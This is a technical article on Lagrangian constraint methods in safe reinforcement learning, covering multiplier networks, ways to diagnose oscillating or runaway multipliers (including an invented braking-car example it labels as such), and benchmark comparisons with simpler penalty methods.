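The experiments cover eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with five seeds each. Robots ranging from a simple point to a simulated ant had to reach goals, press buttons, circle inside a boundary, or run without exceeding a speed limit.

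Four of the seven baselines combine SAC with another Lagrangian method: a scalar multiplier, a multiplier network trained by gradient ascent as in FAC, PID control, and an adaptation of APPO. The fifth, SAC-FPI, uses different policy updates in different regions of the state space. The other two, P3O and CRPO, are on-policy methods.

Zhang and colleagues present the results only as plots. SAC-ALaM had the best overall combination of return and cost when both were averaged over the last 10% of training, and its confidence intervals were narrower than those of the baselines. PID control and the APPO adaptation oscillated less than the scalar multiplier and the plain multiplier network, but often reduced return. On the button tasks, the baselines either violated the constraint severely or became too cautious.

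The overall comparison rescales each task's results between the lowest and highest values, so it shows the ranking but not the size of the differences in the original units. The plots show the average cost per episode, so they don't directly test whether the policy meets the limit at each state. The on-policy baselines may also have needed more than the 4 million steps in these runs, since Spoor and colleagues used 10 million and Stooke and colleagues' longest runs lasted about 40 million.

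The most informative comparison kept the quadratic penalty but replaced regression with gradient ascent. This version oscillated more and had worse returns and costs. Something about the regression update therefore helped, but the experiment doesn't show what. It could have been the fixed target, the limit at zero, or the factor of 2ρ in the step size, although an optimizer that rescales gradients would largely cancel that factor. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether both versions used the same number of multiplier steps. They also didn't test regression without the quadratic penalty, so each part's contribution remains unclear.

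### What the new rules cost

PID control adds two gains to the learning rate of dual ascent, plus the settings for smoothing. It needs almost no extra computation.

ALaM requires a starting value, growth factor and maximum for ρ, as well as an update interval, a number of regression steps and a number of sampled actions. The published settings omit the starting value of ρ. The regression takes little compute because it runs so rarely. The policy's loss takes more, because five actions and two cost critics require ten cost estimates per state instead of two for a single action. Zhang and colleagues report no training times.

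The gains and ρ also depend on the units of reward and cost. If every reward becomes ten times as large, ρ and its maximum must grow tenfold to have the same effect. Stooke and colleagues reduce this dependence by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's norm to the cost gradient's norm. With this scaling, their learning curves on a simple navigation task were nearly identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

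## Diagnosing an unstable run and choosing a remedy

A failing run usually shows swings in the cost per episode or a slow loss of reward. Each can have several causes, and the remedy for one cause can make another worse. Slowing the multiplier's updates, for example, reduces overshoot but also keeps a wrongly high multiplier in place for longer. It is therefore better to find the cause before changing any settings, which takes a few extra logs and one or two short tests.

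### What to log

The most useful log tracks a fixed set of probe states throughout the run. For the braking car, these could be a grid of speeds and distances. For a robot, they could be about 100 simulator states saved from early and late episodes, including some from just before an accident. Batches from the replay buffer can't replace the probe states because their mix of states changes during training, so the average multiplier in a batch can rise even when no individual state's multiplier does.

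Every few thousand updates, the training script should record:

- the multiplier λ(s) and the critic's estimate of the violation g(s) at each probe state
- the median, 90th percentile, 99th percentile and maximum of λ(s) over a batch, because the mean can hide a runaway multiplier (one multiplier of 500 among 255 zeros gives a mean of about 2)
- the share of states at the cap
- the mean multiplier over states with slack, which should approach zero because of complementary slackness
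- the cost critic's estimate minus the measured cost at the probe states
- the norm of the λ-weighted cost gradient divided by the norm of the reward gradient in the policy's update

At a gradient ratio of 0.01 the policy practically ignores cost, and at 100 it practically ignores reward. Some implementations already compute the ratio of the two gradient norms without λ. Spoor and colleagues do this during training in the 2026 revision of their study, now called *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and smooth the ratio with a moving average. They use it for the same rescaling as Stooke and colleagues, so that reward and cost have equal weight at λ = 1.

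One can measure the cost at a probe state by resetting the simulator to that state, running the current policy several times and averaging the discounted costs. If the discounted total has a standard deviation of 1 between runs, the average of 20 runs has a standard error of about 0.22, so a tolerance of 0.1 requires at least 100 runs. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, stopping each run after 1,000 steps leaves out at most about 0.004 of the total. A real robot can't be reset to an arbitrary state, but one can compare the critic's estimate at each visited state with the discounted cost of the rest of the episode.

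### Reading the logs

Under dual ascent, the multiplier peaks after the violation does, even in a healthy run. Swings that don't shrink are the warning sign. In such a run, if the multiplier peaks just as the measured violation reaches zero, it is changing too fast for the policy. If the multiplier is still rising after the measured violation has ended, the critic is lagging behind.

If the multiplier grows steadily at the same few states, the cause is one of the three discussed earlier: infeasibility, an overestimating critic or a policy that is still learning. Comparing the critic's estimate with the measured cost shows whether the critic is overestimating.

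Leakage from other states shows up as a multiplier that rises for thousands of updates at a state where the critic estimates slack. Under that estimate, the state's own updates can only lower its multiplier, so the increase must come from other states through the shared weights. A multiplier that falls at a dangerous state the policy no longer visits suggests forgetting.

### Three tests

*Freezing the multiplier* shows whether the swings depend on it. The test involves saving the run, then training the policy and critics for at least one full cycle without updating the multiplier network. Because the latest multiplier may be at a peak, it is better to freeze its average over a recent cycle, for example by averaging the outputs of several saved copies of the network. If the swings stop, the multiplier was contributing to them. If they continue, the policy and critics are unstable even with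 a fixed penalty, and changing the multiplier's settings won't fix that. The cost may settle above or below the limit, which doesn't matter for this test.

*Replacing the critic's estimate with measured cost* in the multiplier's update shows whether the critic is causing the instability. For a multiplier network, this requires running the policy from a few dozen states before each multiplier update, so it is practical only for short periods in a fast simulator. For a scalar multiplier, some software does this as standard. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, describes an implementation that passes measured episode costs to the multiplier's update.

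If a growing multiplier stops growing under this test, the critic was overestimating the cost. If it keeps growing, the violation is real, and the cost-only policy described earlier can help show whether the state is feasible. The policy still relies on the critic during the test, so it may also be choosing dangerous actions that the critic rates as safe.

Swings may persist even when the costs are exact. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the multiplier's objective for a fixed policy is linear in λ. The best λ therefore jumps from zero to the largest allowed value when the mean cost rises above the limit. The paper's method replaces this objective with a strongly convex one, whose best λ changes continuously.

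*Replacing the network with a table* on a small problem tests for leakage. For the car, 15 speed intervals and 20 distance intervals give 300 cells, each with its own multiplier. If multipliers at safe states fall to zero in the table but stay high in the network, the network's shared weights are keeping them high. No cell must contain both feasible and infeasible states, so at 20 m/s there should be a cell boundary at 40 metres. The table's learning rate should also make its multipliers change about as fast as the network's, or a difference in learning speed could be mistaken for leakage.

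If the multipliers can't be stored in a table, one can temporarily exclude the suspected source states from the multiplier network's training batches. If the multipliers of neighbouring safe states then start to fall, the excluded states were keeping them high.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | First remedy | Cost | Sign of going too far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated swings; λ(s) peaks as the measured violation ends | Multiplier too fast | Freeze λ(s); swings stop | Lower its rate or update it less often | Violations last longer | λ(s) is still far from settling late in the run |
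| Repeated swings; λ(s) rises after the measured violation ends | Critic lags | Use measured cost; swings shrink | More critic updates per policy update | Computing time | Critic's error on new episodes rises |
| Steady growth; measured violation positive | Infeasible states | A cost-only policy also violates the limit | Cap λ(s) | Differences above the cap disappear | Feasible states stay at the cap and still violate |
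| Steady growth; measured violation negative | Critic overestimates | Use measured cost; growth stops | Raise the tolerance above the critic's error | Permits more danger | Measured cost rises to the new limit |
| λ(s) rises where the critic estimates slack | Leakage | Use a table; λ(s) falls to zero | Inputs that separate safe from dangerous states | Requires knowledge of the task | λ(s) differs sharply between almost identical states |
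| λ(s) falls at hazards the policy no longer visits | Forgetting | Return those states to the batches; λ(s) recovers | Reserve part of each batch for old hazards | Fewer recent states per batch | λ(s) rises at safe neighbours |

### A threshold for "infinite" multipliers

Ma and colleagues treat a multiplier as infinite when it exceeds the average norm of the reward gradient divided by the average norm of the cost gradient. This ratio was 2 in their Safety Gym tasks. They call this threshold the simplest choice and leave a more careful design to future work.

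The heuristic has several weaknesses. It assumes that the reward and cost gradients balance at each state on the limit, but because all states share the policy's weights, the gradients have to balance only in total. A feasible state whose own ratio is 5 would also count as infeasible if the average is 2. And states where the cost doesn't depend on the action inflate the threshold. Suppose the reward gradient has norm 1 at ten states, and the cost gradient has norm 1 at one of them and 0 at the rest. The averages are 1 and 0.1, which gives a threshold of 10, although the multiplier should be about 1 at the one state where the action affects the cost. Averaging only over states near the limit is therefore better.

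Several remedies make this threshold harder to use:

- A cap below the threshold rules the test out. One can instead log how often the cap blocks an increase at each probe state, which should happen at most updates if the state is infeasible.
- A slower or later multiplier may not reach the threshold at an infeasible state before training ends.
- A quadratic penalty carries part of the weight on cost. With ρ = 5 and a violation of 0.5, it adds 2.5, so λ(s) = 1 looks harmless although the total weight is 3.5. The sum λ(s) + ρg(s) is the number to watch.
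- Rescaling the cost gradient as Spoor and colleagues do changes the threshold to about 1, because the two gradients then have equal norms.

Remedies can also conflict. Reserving part of each batch for old hazards prevents forgetting, but any infeasible hazards among them keep raising the multipliers of their neighbours, so the multipliers should be capped first.

### An illustrative run from logs to fix

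The following run is an invented illustration. The braking car trains for 2 million updates with a limit of d = 1 and no cap. The multiplier's effective step is 0.00001, and the example ignores the slowdown that softplus causes near zero. Shortly after update 250,000, the reward drops. The logs for two probe states, both at 20 m/s, look like this:

| Update | λ at 30 m | Measured violation at 30 m | λ at 50 m | Measured violation at 50 m |
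|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 14 | 14 | 1.2 | −0.9 |
| 200,000 | 28 | 14 | 2.4 | −0.9 |
| 300,000 | 42 | 14 | 3.6 | −1.0 |

At 30 metres, the multiplier rises by 14 every 100,000 updates, which is the rate expected from a constant violation of 14. The critic estimates a cost of 15.2 and the measured cost is 15, so critic error does not explain the rise. A policy trained only to minimize cost does no better, so the state is infeasible.

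At 50 metres, the multiplier rises even though the critic and the measurements both show slack, which points to leakage. Braking late there has a cost of 0.1 and earns 0.3 more reward than braking early. The policy therefore switches to braking early once λ passes 3, at about update 250,000, which explains the drop in reward. To confirm the leak, the engineer leaves infeasible states out of the multiplier's batches for 50,000 updates. The multiplier at 50 metres falls from 3.6 to 3.1 instead of rising to 4.1.

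The 95th percentile of the gradient ratio among states near the limit is 3, so the engineer restarts the run with a cap of 6 and drops any gradient that would push a multiplier above 6. The multiplier at 30 metres now reaches the cap after about 43,000 updates. By then the multiplier at 50 metres has risen to 0.5, but it falls back to near zero by update 100,000.

The cap exposes an oscillation at 41 metres, where the car can only just stop. Leakage had hidden it by keeping the multiplier so high that the car always braked hard. Now the multiplier swings between 0.1 and 0.9 every 250,000 updates, and the measured violation swings between −1 and 1. Freezing the multiplier at its average of 0.5 ends the swings, so the engineer cuts the multiplier's learning rate to a quarter. In the earlier model with a lagging critic, the same cut, from the stability limit of 0.06 to 0.015, shrinks each swing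 to about 9% of the one before.

The lower rate makes the multiplier change more slowly. At a violation of 1, it needs 200,000 updates to rise from zero to 0.5, compared with 50,000 before. The multiplier at 50 metres takes about 400,000 updates to return to zero instead of 100,000. At a sixteenth of the original rate, the rise to 0.5 would take 800,000 updates, or 40% of the run, so the engineer stops at a quarter of the original rate.

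### How networks compare with simpler methods

If a run still fails after such repairs, a simpler method may work as well. *SafeRL-Kit* compared five methods on two simulated driving tasks in 2022, with five random seeds. In SpeedLimit, a car earns reward for driving forward and incurs a cost of 1 for every step above 1.5 m/s. In MetaDrive, it has to reach a series of markers without hitting anything or leaving the road. Two of the methods correct the policy's actions instead of learning a multiplier. Safety Layer moves each action to the nearest one that a linear model predicts to be safe, and Recovery RL hands control to a second policy when the predicted risk is too high.

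| Method | SpeedLimit reward | SpeedLimit cost | MetaDrive success | MetaDrive cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier network (FAC) | 632 | 7.8 | 68% | 3.3 |
| Scalar multiplier | 566 | 7.3 | 74% | 9.2 |
| Fixed penalty (EPO) | 685 | 5.4 | 73% | 4.3 |
| Safety Layer | 652 | 76.3 | 73% | 12.9 |
| Recovery RL | 624 | 187.1 | 78% | 14.2 |

The network's clearest advantage over the scalar is its lower cost on MetaDrive. On SpeedLimit, the two methods' confidence intervals overlap for both reward and cost. Both methods were sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate, and raising it hurt FAC the most. The fixed penalty did well on both tasks, but *SafeRL-Kit* also introduced that method, so this was not a neutral test.

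*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of simulated robots, compares only existing methods, all built on TRPO. On tasks with eight hazards, the multiplier network gave steadier and generally better reward than a scalar multiplier but also higher costs, especially for a swimming robot and a four-legged one. Runaway multipliers would have had the opposite effect. One possible explanation is that the objective printed in the paper multiplies λ(s) by the policy's average violation instead of the violation at s. If the code does the same, the network gets no signal about which states are dangerous.

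Two papers that propose other algorithms include the same pair as baselines. In *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023), a swimming robot had a lower cost with the network than with the scalar when there was one hazard (0.24 against 0.41) or four (0.20 against 0.40), but a higher cost when there were eight (0.56 against 0.42). In *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), a simple robot had to avoid one, four or eight pillars, and its cost was 14% to 43% lower with the network than with the scalar. The rewards differed by less than 3% in all six cases.

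The newest of these comparisons, by Zhang and colleagues in 2026, found strong oscillation in both, but they ran it to test their own method. All of these comparisons measure average cost, which a scalar multiplier controls directly. A network is meant to keep individual states within the limit, and only measures such as Ma and colleagues' count of dangerous episodes show whether it does. FAC had far fewer dangerous episodes than the scalar methods.

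### When to give up the network

A single scalar multiplier is the better choice if the requirement concerns an average, such as total energy use. It is also enough if the network's multipliers are nearly equal at all the probe states on the limit. A scalar still needs tuning. According to OmniSafe, setting its starting value or learning rate too high can lead to low reward, and setting either too low can lead to violations.

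A fixed penalty of κ max(0, g(s)) applies the limit at every state without a multiplier network, because it is nonzero only where the limit is exceeded. It suits tasks where the units of reward and cost are fixed and a multiplier network still oscillates with a cap and a lower learning rate. As with a cap, a high percentile of the gradient ratio near the limit is a reasonable first value for κ. One can then double κ until the measured violations stop falling.

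A fixed weight on all cost, including cost below the limit, is less reliable. Spoor and colleagues swept this weight for each of 16 combinations of task and cost limit, and even with the best weight, the average cost exceeded the limit in seven. Among the methods that met the limit, the fixed weight had the highest return in only two cases, compared with seven for gradient ascent and six for PI control.

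The network is worth keeping if its multipliers differ several-fold between states on the limit and the measured costs confirm that those differences are needed. It is also the only one of these options whose multiplier can show an operator that a particular state is dangerous, if the cap is high enough for that state's multiplier to stand out.
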